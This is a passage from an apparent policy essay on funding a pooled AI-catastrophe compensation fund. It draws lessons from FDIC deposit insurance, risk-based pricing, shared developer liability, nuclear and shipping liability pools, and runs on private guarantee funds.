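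A shared cause doesn't have to bring down every bank it affects. When interest rates rose in the third quarter of 2026, US banks' unrealized losses on securities went from $327 billion to $486 billion, according to EconoTimes, yet the FDIC had only 39 banks on its problem list. Banks hold different amounts of the affected bonds and different amounts of capital to absorb the losses. The same could be true of developers, so the example in which one cause hits all six for the full $30 billion is pessimistic.

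The bank failures that began in 2008 took the US deposit insurance fund from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, according to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the agency's history of the crisis. The fund's balance was negative for seven quarters.

The fund entered the crisis weaker than it might have been because the law had limited when the FDIC could charge banks. From 1996 to 2006, a mostly prosperous period, the FDIC could not charge healthy banks as long as the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits, so at least 90% of institutions paid nothing. Members of an AI fund would probably ask for the same relief after a few years without a claim.

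The fund still had cash when its balance was negative, because the FDIC subtracts the expected cost of future failures from the balance as soon as it foresees them. By the end of 2009 it had set aside $44 billion for banks that were still open. But its cash was falling too, from more than $53 billion in mid-2008 to just under $30 billion a year later, and the FDIC expected to run short in early 2010.

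The FDIC first charged banks an extra $5.5 billion in September 2009, which was not enough to keep the fund's balance positive. It then made them pay more than three years of regular charges in advance, which brought in $45.7 billion on December 30. Banks could record the early payment as an asset, so it didn't reduce their earnings or capital at a time when the industry was losing money. The fund always had enough cash to pay depositors.

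Afterwards, the FDIC calculated how large the fund needed to be to survive the crises of the previous 60 years with steady charges and without falling below zero. It found that the fund would have needed more than 2% of insured deposits before each crisis began, and it based its present target on that finding. An AI fund has no comparable record of losses from which to calculate a target.

### What an AI fund could fall back on

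Deposit insurance survived the cluster of failures because the FDIC could draw on the assets of failed banks, charges on the surviving banks, and credit from the government, as well as its reserve.

At the end of 2009, the fund was owed $38.4 billion from the resolution of failed banks, according to the FDIC's *2009 Annual Report*. A failed bank usually has substantial assets to sell, because it used its customers' deposits to buy them. The FDIC also saved cash by agreeing to share future losses with the banks that took over failed banks' loans, instead of paying for those losses up front.

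A developer's assets have no such relation to the harm it causes. If the fund paid victims $30 billion and recovered $5 billion by selling the developer's computers and contracts, it would lose 83% of what it paid. If incidents at several developers had the same cause, the fund could recover even less, because the most likely buyers are other developers with the same problem.

A bank deposit insurance fund can rely on charges to surviving members much more than an AI fund could. Thousands of banks were still open in 2009, and many had been building up cash. The deposit insurance fund can still grow quickly. It gained $16.1 billion in the year to June 2025, mostly from regular charges to its members, regreport.info reported.

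With six developers, the cost to each survivor rises steeply as more of them fail. If one had a $30 billion loss that it couldn't pay, the other five would owe $6 billion each. If two had such losses, the other four would owe $15 billion each, and if three did, the other three would owe $30 billion each. If the shared cause hit all six, the fund could only charge developers that had losses of their own. A very rich developer might still contribute, but a fund that depended on this would be relying on one or two companies.

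Collecting regular charges early wouldn't help much either. The FDIC's advance covered thirteen quarters. In the example, thirteen quarters of contributions at $3.6 billion a year come to $11.7 billion, less than half the cost of one incident.

The remaining option is to borrow from the government. In May 2009, Congress raised the amount the FDIC could borrow from the Treasury from $30 billion to $100 billion, and temporarily to $500 billion. The FDIC borrowed nothing, but the larger credit line was one reason it could charge banks a smaller extra fee than it had first planned. In the early 1990s, it borrowed up to $15 billion from another part of the Treasury and repaid it in full by August 1993.

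An AI fund would have government credit only if a legislature granted it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's 2020 plan didn't provide for any because it assumed that very large shocks were remote. A loan would let the fund spread the cost of a disaster over many years when it couldn't spread it across its members. Repaying $180 billion over 20 years would take $1.5 billion a year from each of six developers, before interest and on top of their normal contributions. The developers would have to stay in business long enough to repay it.

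## Charging contributions that keep developers careful

The six developers in the reserve example paid the same contribution because they carried the same risk. Real developers will differ in risk, and a fund that charges careless members no more than careful ones gives neither group a reason to spend money on safety. US deposit insurance charged banks a flat rate for almost sixty years, with results that an incident fund should be designed to avoid.

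### The guarantee as an option

A put option is the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. Its owner uses it only if the thing is worth less than that price. Merton (1977) showed in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* that a deposit guarantee gives a bank's shareholders the same right. The shareholders keep any value the bank's assets have beyond what it owes depositors. If the assets are worth less than the deposits, the shareholders can walk away, and the guarantor takes the assets and pays the depositors in full, as if the shareholders had sold it the assets for the amount of the deposits.

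Suppose a bank has $105 million in assets and will owe insured depositors $100 million in a year. It can make safe loans that will be worth either $100 million or $110 million, with equal probability, or risky loans that will be worth either $85 million or $125 million, also with equal probability. Both average $105 million. The safe loans leave the shareholders with $5 million on average and cost the guarantor nothing. The risky loans leave the shareholders with either nothing or $25 million, an average of $12.5 million, and the guarantor has to pay $15 million half the time. The shareholders gain $7.5 million on average by choosing the risky loans, all of it at the guarantor's expense.

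Merton priced this right with the Black–Scholes formula, which traders use to value options. Let x be the bank's assets divided by the present value of its insured claims, T the length of the guarantee in years, and σ the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly percentage changes. The guarantee then costs, per dollar of insured claims:

Φ(σ√T − d) − xΦ(−d), where d = (ln x + σ²T/2) / (σ√T)

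Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. For a one-year guarantee with assets at 105% of claims and 5% volatility, d is 1.001 and the guarantee costs 0.1709 − 1.05 × 0.1585, or about 0.45% of the claims. At 15% volatility, d is 0.400 and the guarantee costs 0.4012 − 1.05 × 0.3445, or about 3.95% of the claims.

| Assets as a share of insured claims | 5% volatility | 10% volatility | 15% volatility |
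|---|---|---|---|
| 105% | 0.45% | 2.06% | 3.95% |
| 110% | 0.06% | 0.95% | 2.50% |
| 120% | practically zero | 0.15% | 0.89% |

Tripling the volatility of the thinly capitalized bank makes its guarantee almost nine times as expensive. If the guarantor charged every bank 1%, the safest bank in the top row would pay more than twice what its cover was worth, while the riskiest would get a subsidy of nearly 3% of its insured claims every year. A supervisor who looked only at capital would also misjudge the cost, because a bank with assets at 120% of claims and 15% volatility costs twice as much to guarantee as one with assets at 105% of claims and 5% volatility.

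The subsidy also affects how fast banks grow. *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?* uses Merton's model to show that when insurance is too cheap, banks with riskier assets want to take in more deposits. So a flat charge can shift business toward the banks most likely to fail.

### What happened when banks paid a flat rate

The 1933 law that created the FDIC required it to charge every bank the same rate, according to the FDIC's history of its pricing. Between 1935 and 1989 the rate never exceeded 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits. That was roughly enough for a bank with assets at 110% of claims and 5% volatility, whose insurance is worth about 6 cents per $100 by Merton's formula. By the same formula, that bank should have paid $2.50 if its assets had 15% volatility.

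Savings and loan associations, which specialized in home mortgages, had a separate federal insurer that also charged a flat rate. They had lent for up to 30 years at fixed interest, and when interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many became insolvent. The insurer didn't have the money to close them all, so regulators allowed many to stay open. Meanwhile, Congress let the associations make riskier loans and raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per depositor.

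The owners of an insolvent association had little reason to be careful. Suppose it had $95 million in assets and owed $100 million. If it made safe loans that were equally likely to end up worth $90 million or $100 million, the owners would get nothing either way. A property gamble with equal chances of ending up worth $60 million or $130 million would have the same average value, but the owners would get $30 million if it succeeded. The gamble would also raise the insurer's average loss from $5 million to $20 million, and depositors would have no reason to object because they were insured.

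More than 1,000 savings and loan associations failed between 1986 and 1995. The cleanup cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Rising interest rates caused the first losses and some managers committed fraud, so moral hazard explains only part of the losses. But the flat charge for insurance and the delay in closing insolvent associations made gambling with insured money attractive, which made the eventual bill much larger.

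Other countries had similar trouble. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that those with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis, after allowing for economic conditions such as growth and inflation. The effect was larger where the insurance covered more, where banks could set their own interest rates, and where institutions were weak, for example because courts were unreliable or officials corrupt.

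A comparison like this can mislead if countries adopt insurance because their banks are already in trouble. Kgari (2026) tried to avoid this problem in a study of African banking by using changes in coverage that came from regional and international pressure. More generous coverage made banking more stable. Banks' profits became steadier, but they also lent less to the private sector, so some of the stability came from giving borrowers less credit.

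The two studies cover different countries and periods, so both findings can hold. Together they suggest that a guarantee's effect on risk depends heavily on the conditions around it, including how well supervisors can monitor and restrain banks. An incident fund in the United States would start without supervisors who can examine developers as thoroughly as bank examiners examine banks.

### How banks pay for risk now

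Congress ordered the FDIC in 1991 to link charges to risk, and it began doing so in 1993. For a bank with less than $10 billion in assets that has been insured for at least five years, the charge now depends on financial ratios and on supervisors' ratings of its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market changes. For large banks, the FDIC uses a more complex scorecard that also includes how much their failure would cost, according to S&P Global.

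The small-bank formula comes from a statistical model of a bank's chance of failing within three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Issues Final Rule on Small Bank Deposit Insurance* (2016). The formula replaced risk categories, so a bank whose condition worsens now pays a little more instead of jumping to a much higher rate. In mid-2026, established community banks paid a starting rate of between 5 and 32 basis points, or hundredths of a percent, the Kansas City Fed reports. At those rates, a bank charged on $1 billion would pay between $500,000 and $3.2 million a year.

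In June 2026 the FDIC proposed lower rates and a new discount of up to one basis point for large banks. To qualify, a bank would have to prepare to share information that the FDIC could use to run and sell the bank if it failed, ABA Banking Journal reported. A bank assessed on $200 billion would save up to $20 million a year from the discount. An incident fund could similarly charge less to developers that let inspectors see their safety tests, security and incident records, even before it had a good way to measure risk.

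Copying the rest would be harder. The FDIC revised its formulas in 2011 and 2016 using what it had learned from hundreds of bank failures over two financial crises. Nobody has a similar record of failed AI developers to use in working out which ratios predict a catastrophe.

### What a charge on developers has to do

Merton's formula can't price an incident fund directly, because it applies to a bank whose debts to depositors are fixed while the value of its assets changes. An AI catastrophe can raise what a developer owes victims from nothing one day to $100 billion the next. The fund's promise is therefore closer to an option on the size of the harm, which pays the amount by which the harm exceeds the developer's assets.

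The developer described at the start has $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The fund would pay $95 billion if the harm occurred, so covering this developer has an expected cost of $950 million a year. The developer could remove the danger for $200 million a year, but with no fund, or one that charges a flat rate, this would save its shareholders only $50 million a year in expected losses. If the fund charged the developer its expected cost, removing the danger would also save the $950 million charge, for a total of $1 billion a year.

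The charge doesn't have to be exact. If the fund detected only a fraction of the improvement and cut the charge by that fraction of $950 million, the developer would still gain from the safety measure as long as the fraction exceeded about 16%. For a measure that cost $600 million, the fund would have to detect about 58%. But a charge based on something the safety measure doesn't affect would add no incentive to adopt it, even if the fund predicted its total losses perfectly and collected enough to cover them.

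Financial markets offer little help with the estimate. Option pricing methods can be used for products that nobody has insured before, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies them to digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. The method requires the value and volatility of the assets backing the tokens. An AI developer's share price moves mostly with investors' expectations of future profits, and it contains almost no information about the harm a fund would pay for, because shareholders lose their whole stake whether the damages are five times the company's assets or fifty.

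### Friedman's shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should have to cover the rest. Friedman took the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, which charge surviving insurers to protect the customers of failed ones.

Riskier developers would pay a larger share. Friedman suggests estimating a developer's risk with a formula that includes the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models (the values they learn in training) and its revenue from AI products. He compares this with how the FDIC combines several measures of a bank's risk. Ordinary insurance could pay first, with the other developers paying only once it ran out.

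Suppose six developers each have $10 billion in assets and an independent 2% chance a year of causing $30 billion of harm. If one causes that harm, it pays $10 billion and the other five split the remaining $20 billion, which is $4 billion each if their shares are equal. Each developer would pay an average of $400 million a year for the others' failures.

If one developer halves its own risk, its expected loss from its own accidents falls by $100 million a year, and the other five save $200 million a year between them. If shares stayed equal, the developer would save nothing more. If the formula halved its weight, its share of each bill would fall from a fifth to a ninth, saving it another $178 million a year. The riskiness formula therefore supplies nearly all of the missing incentive, provided that it takes the improvement into account. A formula based only on size would give the developer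 the $178 million saving for shrinking, but not for becoming safer at the same size.

Friedman offers several answers to the worry that developers would be less careful if their rivals shared the cost. The simplest is an exhaustion threshold, which requires the developer that caused the harm to pay all it can before anyone else contributes. In the example, that developer loses all $10 billion whether or not its rivals share the remaining $20 billion, so sharing doesn't reduce its incentive to be careful.

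Friedman doubts, though, that the responsible developer's funds should always be exhausted before the others pay. That developer might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous competitor might hire its staff and buy its assets. He suggests instead that the others start paying after a fixed sum or a percentage of the responsible developer's capacity, or that an official decide. If they started paying after the first $5 billion in the example, the developer would save only $50 million from its own accidents by halving its risk, instead of $100 million. To offset this weaker incentive, Friedman would treat the others' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay over time, or deny it government grants and legal protections.

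He also points out that the existing system has something like moral hazard, since a developer that can't pay leaves the loss with its victims. His scheme would move that loss to companies with some influence over the industry, which would then have more reason to restrain a rival they expected to become reckless. The argument is good as far as motives go, but it assumes developers can find out what a rival is doing and do something about it.

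His scheme also depends on courts holding developers liable. The law is unsettled, so the first developer to cause a catastrophe might win its case, and the others would then owe nothing.

### Could developers watch each other?

Each developer would get only part of the benefit from watching a rival. In the example, persuading one developer to halve its risk saves each of the other five $40 million a year. An inspection program that achieved this for $100 million would save the five a total of $200 million, but no single developer would pay for it, so they would have to share the cost.

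They would also need access to each other's internal information. Inspectors need to know the things competitors would most like to learn, such as how a model behaves without its safeguards or how close the next one is to completion. Hugging Face had its own records to search and still couldn't tell whose models had broken in until OpenAI said so, and a rival without access to either company's records would have known even less. Because Friedman's shares are relative, each developer could also cut its own bill by making a rival look more dangerous than it was.

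Even if a developer found that a rival was careless, it couldn't charge the rival more for coverage or refuse to cover it, as an insurer could. It could complain to a regulator, or the industry could agree on common standards. Friedman expects competition law to allow genuine safety agreements but would add an explicit exemption to be sure. The exemption would need limits, since an agreement to delay risky models might also keep prices high.

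Friedman expects that developers might set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large US law firms have done despite competing for clients. Members that met minimum safety standards would get basic cover, and those that did more could buy extra layers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) argues for a developers' mutual that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. A mutual could employ inspectors to score each member's risk and share the score with the other members without revealing the secrets behind it. The mutual could charge careless members more or expel them.

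The US nuclear industry's inspection institute shows that companies can supervise each other, but when it was founded in 1979, electric utilities mostly served separate territories and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers, investors and engineers, so an AI mutual would probably need inspectors whom no member could dismiss and a regulator that could act on their findings.

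### Measuring risk by size

Computing power and revenue are attractive bases for contributions because a fund can measure them and developers would find large amounts hard to hide. The US government once used a similar method to charge nuclear plant operators for indemnity, multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the only precaution this could have encouraged was building a smaller plant.

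Computing power is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Future of Life Institute's model legislation sets its threshold at that number, so a charge that began there would have missed them. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it remains a reasonable sign of a developer's ambitions, even if it doesn't show how dangerous a particular model is.

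Trout's remedy is to charge for "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficient the algorithms are. If algorithms became four times as efficient, a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 2 × 10²⁶. A government agency would have to estimate the multiplier, and the best evidence would be inside companies that treat their methods as trade secrets. Effective compute measures capability but doesn't measure how careful a developer is, so two developers that trained equally capable models would pay the same even if only one had secured its systems. If the count included computing power used to make a model safer, the careful developer would pay more.

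Revenue is a flawed measure of risk for different reasons. A developer that sells a chatbot for writing birthday cards may earn as much as one whose models control factory equipment. A model can also do damage before it earns anything. OpenAI was still testing the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. A charge on revenue would at least fall on companies that could afford it. The fund could sensibly use both measures to set a starting charge, which inspectors could then raise or lower after examining a developer's security, testing and past incidents.

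### Asking experts

The fund could instead ask people who understand the technology how likely a disaster is. Trout's 2024 paper proposes a compulsory government program in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run. An agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a regular survey would estimate how likely they are. The respondents would include the developers, since they know things outsiders don't.

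Nobody can check a forecast of a disaster that may never happen, so the survey would pay respondents by a rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster exceeds 0.5%. Respondents predict on average that 25% will answer yes, but 40% do. Each yes scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47, and each no scores the natural logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

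The rule encourages honesty because people treat their own view as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than other people predict, so she expects to do best by answering truthfully. This holds only if she expects most others to be honest too.

Developers would have a reason to play down the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests either paying enough for honest answers that lying isn't worth it, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, each developer would still have a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risks, which Trout sees as useful because it makes collusion harder. Independent experts would outnumber developers, and the government would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. But the more the experts outnumber developers, the less the result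 reflects the inside knowledge that was the reason for including developers.

The truth serum also pays experts for sincere answers even when they are wrong. If most experts share a mistake, they still get paid, and the fund charges the wrong amount. Sincere opinions vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of them put it at 25% or more. A fee based on the higher estimates would be at least five times as high as one based on the median.

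Trout's program would charge for risks that no fund could pay out on, including human extinction. The fee would then work like a tax on danger, and most of its benefit would come from developers reducing that danger. Trout wants the money to support safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with several backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If one developer gives a project $16 million, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $4 million each, the government adds $48 million, for a total of $64 million.

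### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Insurers have more practice than AI experts at putting a price on damage. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters every year, as it already does for terrorism. Under the terrorism insurance program, the Treasury writes a detailed scenario and insurers calculate what they would owe. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack that disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

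This exercise estimates how bad a disaster would be but not how likely it is, and a fund needs both to calculate its expected costs. Even if insurers agree that an attack would cost $50 billion, the expected cost is $50 million a year at an annual probability of 0.1% and $500 million at 1%. An AI version would also have to measure total harm, not just insurers' losses, because insurers that exclude AI from their policies could truthfully answer that a catastrophe would cost them nothing.

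*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller method that includes probabilities. It sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies only on past events gives the last two groups no weight, so the estimate is too low. In the proposed process, one team writes scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. Repeating the process moves disasters from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

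Suppose the underwriters estimate that a failure across hospital networks has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion, and that a collapse of cloud services has a 0.2% chance and would cost $150 billion. The expected costs are $200 million and $300 million a year, or $500 million together. An estimate based only on past losses would have been zero. But the $500 million total depends partly on how many scenarios the writers had time to invent, and it can count the same danger twice if scenarios overlap. Vivid stories may also make unlikely disasters seem probable. Keeping the scenario writers and underwriters apart should help, and *Dark Speculation* argues that underwriting can calm exaggerated fears by forcing people to give implausible stories a low probability.

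If the fund uses the same scenario to set every developer's charge, they all pay the same amount, whatever safeguards they have. To give developers an incentive, the fund could estimate how much a particular safeguard would reduce the loss and lower the charge for developers that have it. For example, if the ability to shut down stolen copies of a model reduced the expected cost of a scenario from $300 million to $200 million, the fund could cut the charge by up to $100 million. *Dark Speculation* gives some support for this approach, since it recommends scenarios that describe in detail what causes a disaster and what might limit it.

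Insurers that cover developers with their own money have a stronger reason to get such estimates right. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to American car insurers, which fund an institute that tests vehicle safety. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged clients to tick boxes instead of preventing harm, as Trout acknowledges in the 2025 article on regulation by insurance. Trout and colleagues also warn that traditional actuarial models will struggle to keep up with changes in the technology.

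### If inability to pay isn't the main problem

Trout's 2025 article asks when insurance makes companies more careful overall, despite moral hazard. An insurer's prices, inspections and research can do this only if something was already making the company too careless and the insurer can correct it. The textbook example is a company's inability to pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout concludes, with some surprise, that this is probably not the most important cause of carelessness among the largest AI developers.

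The conclusion contradicts Trout's earlier work, which treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, and so has a professional interest in the wider claim that insurance can make AI safer. Trout says the research was complete before the job began and that the company didn't fund it.

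Part of the argument is that the richest developers could survive a $20 billion liability, which Trout takes as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The rest is that other pressures matter more:

- Developers, especially startups that are losing money, are racing for market share.
- Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results. A developer that pays for it bears the whole cost and gets only some of the benefit.
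- Young companies with confident founders may simply underestimate the danger.

Customers push developers to fix everyday errors, because unreliable products sell badly. They put much less pressure on developers to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. Trout finds a hint of this in a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% of whom wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the share who wanted this stayed the same, but fewer people answered "much more".

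The argument depends heavily on the $20 billion figure. A state-backed incident fund would be meant for larger losses, and far fewer developers could pay $180 billion, the cost of the worst year in the reserve example. Studies of environmental damage, which Trout also cites, find strong evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause, and that compulsory insurance can help. So inability to pay may matter little for medium-sized AI accidents but a great deal for the largest catastrophes the fund would cover.

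If Trout is even partly right, a fund that only covered damages developers couldn't pay would compensate victims without changing developers' conduct much. A yearly charge could change it more than the threat of a lawsuit, because an overconfident founder has to pay the charge whether or not she believes in the risk. But the savings from a lower charge would have to outweigh the value of staying ahead of competitors. A developer that thought a six-month lead was worth $10 billion wouldn't give it up to save the $178 million in the earlier example.

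A fund could pay for research that no developer would pay for alone. Suppose a $300 million project would save each of six developers $80 million in expected losses. The project would cost any one of them more than it saved, but a mutual that insured all six would save $480 million and have good reason to fund it.

Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, ideally from a single mutual covering the few leading developers, and would leave ordinary product accidents to the market. The rules would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it owned and that covered nobody else, because the developer would only be moving its own money around and no outsider would have a reason to check its work.

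## Collecting the money and standing behind the fund

Even a compulsory mutual has to decide whether to collect money from its members in advance, as California's Wildfire Fund does, or after an incident. Most existing pools do both, and nearly all have some form of government backing.

### Paying before or after

A reserve is expensive because developers lose the profit they could have made with the money, while a call costs them nothing until there is an incident. In the reserve example, each of six developers has a 2% chance a year of an incident that costs the fund $30 billion, so expected claims are $3.6 billion a year. Suppose the developers pre-fund one incident and the fund keeps the $30 billion in government bonds that earn 4%. If the developers could have earned 15% by investing it in their own businesses, the reserve costs them $3.3 billion a year in lost profit, which nearly doubles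 the price of the cover.

A call can work when one developer fails and the other five are healthy. But in the version of the example with a shared cause, 30% of all the money the fund expects to owe falls due in years when every member has been damaged. Calls fail in those years because the members who must pay have suffered the same loss, and raising the amount each member has promised doesn't help.

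A catastrophe at one developer could leave the other five members owing the fund money just as their revenue stopped, even if they had no incident themselves. Japan shut down undamaged reactors after Fukushima, and a government might likewise order every developer's most capable models offline.

As a compromise, a developer could keep its money but give the fund a claim on some of its assets as collateral. Data center equipment or shares in other AI companies would be poor collateral, because an AI catastrophe could make them hard to sell. Government bonds would hold their value, but the money invested in them would again be idle. A bank could instead guarantee the developer's payment for a yearly fee, but banks might be unwilling to guarantee several billion dollars for each of six companies that might all fail together.

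Pre-funding is easiest when losses are small and unrelated. The Nebraska Department of Insurance's *Nebraska Hospital-Medical Liability Act Annual Report for the Year 2025* describes a medical malpractice fund that hospitals and doctors finance through a yearly surcharge on their insurance premiums. Under policies issued or renewed in 2025, a hospital's own insurer pays the first $800,000 of a claim, and the fund pays the rest up to a total of $2.25 million. The most a single claim could cost the fund is therefore $1.45 million, whereas one AI catastrophe could use up an entire incident fund.

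### Nuclear plants

US nuclear operators would raise most of the money for a major accident after it happened. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, for which the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A 5% surcharge can bring the total for one accident, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. The industry's liability is capped at that amount, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains.

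The money would arrive slowly because the law, to protect the owners' finances, limits calls to $24.7 million per reactor a year, or about $2.3 billion in all. In the first year after a very large accident, private insurance and calls would together provide about $2.8 billion, and collecting the rest would take more than six years. The law, in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, lets the NRC ask Congress for the missing money or, with Congress's approval, borrow it from the Treasury. Reactor owners then repay it with interest. The second layer would therefore work largely as a public loan that the industry repays, and victims would get the money promptly only if Congress acted promptly.

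The law also deals with owners who can't pay. The NRC can let a company with several reactors pay part of its bill later, with interest, if paying the full amount would cause hardship to the company or its electricity customers. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay in its place. The guarantee agreement can give the NRC a claim on the plant and its revenues, and can make loss of the license automatic. An AI fund could copy the claim on revenues, but US developers have no general operating license to lose.

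The second layer has never been used. Three Mile Island, the costliest accident so far under the act, led to about $71 million in payments, well within the $140 million available from private insurers. A larger accident could exceed both layers. Fukushima involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and the Japanese government had to step in. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit for a similar US accident at $47.8 billion, because reactor owners across the country would have to contribute separately for each damaged reactor. They could then owe almost $500 million for every reactor they own.

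Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual, covers damage to the plants themselves. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site to pay for making the reactor safe and cleaning up, and the mutual is the only company that provides it. According to the rating agency AM Best, the mutual aims to be able to pay two losses at the full policy limit. It can also call on members for up to ten times their annual premium, though it has never done so. To make sure they could pay, it requires each member to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral.

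An AI mutual could adopt the same test. But a good credit rating shows that a company can probably pay its debts in the conditions lenders expect, and the mutual would probably call for money in much worse conditions. Many utilities can also recover costs from customers who have no other supplier, but an AI developer that raised its prices to pay for a rival's catastrophe might lose customers to a company outside the fund.

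### Shipowners and insurers

Shipowners have pooled their liabilities since the nineteenth century through protection and indemnity clubs, mutual insurers that pay for oil spills, collisions and injured crew. Twelve clubs, which between them insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, share their largest claims. For the 2026/27 policy year they divide each claim as follows, according to the UK P&I Club (2025):

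| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs together |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Extra reinsurance that the clubs buy jointly |

The clubs also own a reinsurer, Hydra, which takes part of the two middle layers. Each club has a separate account there that can't be used to pay the other clubs' debts, as the International Group of P&I Clubs' *2025/26 Pool and GXL Reinsurance contract structure* explains. Developers might object less to paying into an AI fund in advance if each had an account like this, because a rival's bankruptcy couldn't consume the money. But money that couldn't be used for a rival's victims would no longer be pooled, so some of each contribution would have to go into a common account.

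For most risks, reinsurers will pay any number of claims in a year, but they limit what they pay for linked losses. On the part of claims above $750 million, they pay at most $1.6 billion a year for malicious cyberattacks and the same amount for pandemics. The clubs would share anything beyond that among themselves. So even a pool with a very long record can't buy unlimited cover for the kind of loss that an AI fund would mostly exist to pay.

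Nearly all state insurance guaranty associations, the model for Friedman's plan, collect money only after an insurer fails. The surviving insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, usually up to 1% or 2% of those premiums a year, and can often recover the cost through higher prices or lower taxes. In 1992, Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several Florida insurers and left the survivors with heavy claims. The normal charge couldn't raise enough, so the legislature allowed a second charge to repay bonds over several years. Investors bought the bonds because Floridians would keep needing home insurance. They might be less sure of the future revenue of an AI industry that had just caused a catastrophe.

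### How a pool can start a run

In 1985, about 70 savings institutions in Ohio belonged to a private deposit guarantee fund that the state had not committed to back. In early March, one of the largest, Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati, faced losses of about $150 million after a Florida securities dealer collapsed. The fund had only about $130 million. Depositors at the other institutions realized the fund could no longer protect them and began to withdraw their money, although most of those institutions had no connection with the dealer. On March 15 the governor closed all of them. They could generally reopen fully only after qualifying for federal deposit insurance or merging with an institution that had it. Private guarantee funds collapsed in much the same way in Maryland two months later and in Rhode Island at the start of 1991.

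The deposit insurance fund had linked sound institutions to a failing one, and an AI fund could do the same. If business customers and insurers dealt with all six developers because the fund backed them, a $30 billion payout for one developer would empty a $30 billion reserve and leave the other five without that backing on the same day. The AI fund therefore needs to establish in advance who would pay for a second incident.

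Members can run from the fund as depositors run from a bank. Suppose one developer fails and leaves the other five to pay $20 billion, and membership is worth $4.5 billion to each of them because customers avoid developers outside the fund. If all five stay, each pays $4 billion, which is less than membership is worth. If one leaves, the other four owe $5 billion each, which is more than membership is worth, so they want to leave as well. A member that expects even one other to leave should therefore leave first. As in Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank, either everyone stays or everyone runs. Requiring leavers to pay their share of any earlier incident, here $4 billion, removes the reason to run, because leaving no longer saves them anything.

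US savings and loan associations tried to escape charges like this in the 1980s. Their federal insurer, which was running out of money, began charging them extra in 1985. Healthy associations looked for ways to move to the FDIC, which charged less, and in 1987 Congress temporarily stopped them from leaving.

Pension plans that several employers share have a permanent version of this rule. Under a 1980 US law, an employer that leaves an underfunded plan has to pay a share of the shortfall. The delivery company UPS paid $6.1 billion to leave the Central States plan in 2007. An exit charge can stop a solvent employer from escaping its debts, but other employers in that plan went bankrupt and couldn't pay their full share, which left more for the remaining members to cover. In December 2022 the federal government gave the plan nearly $36 billion to keep it from running out of money.

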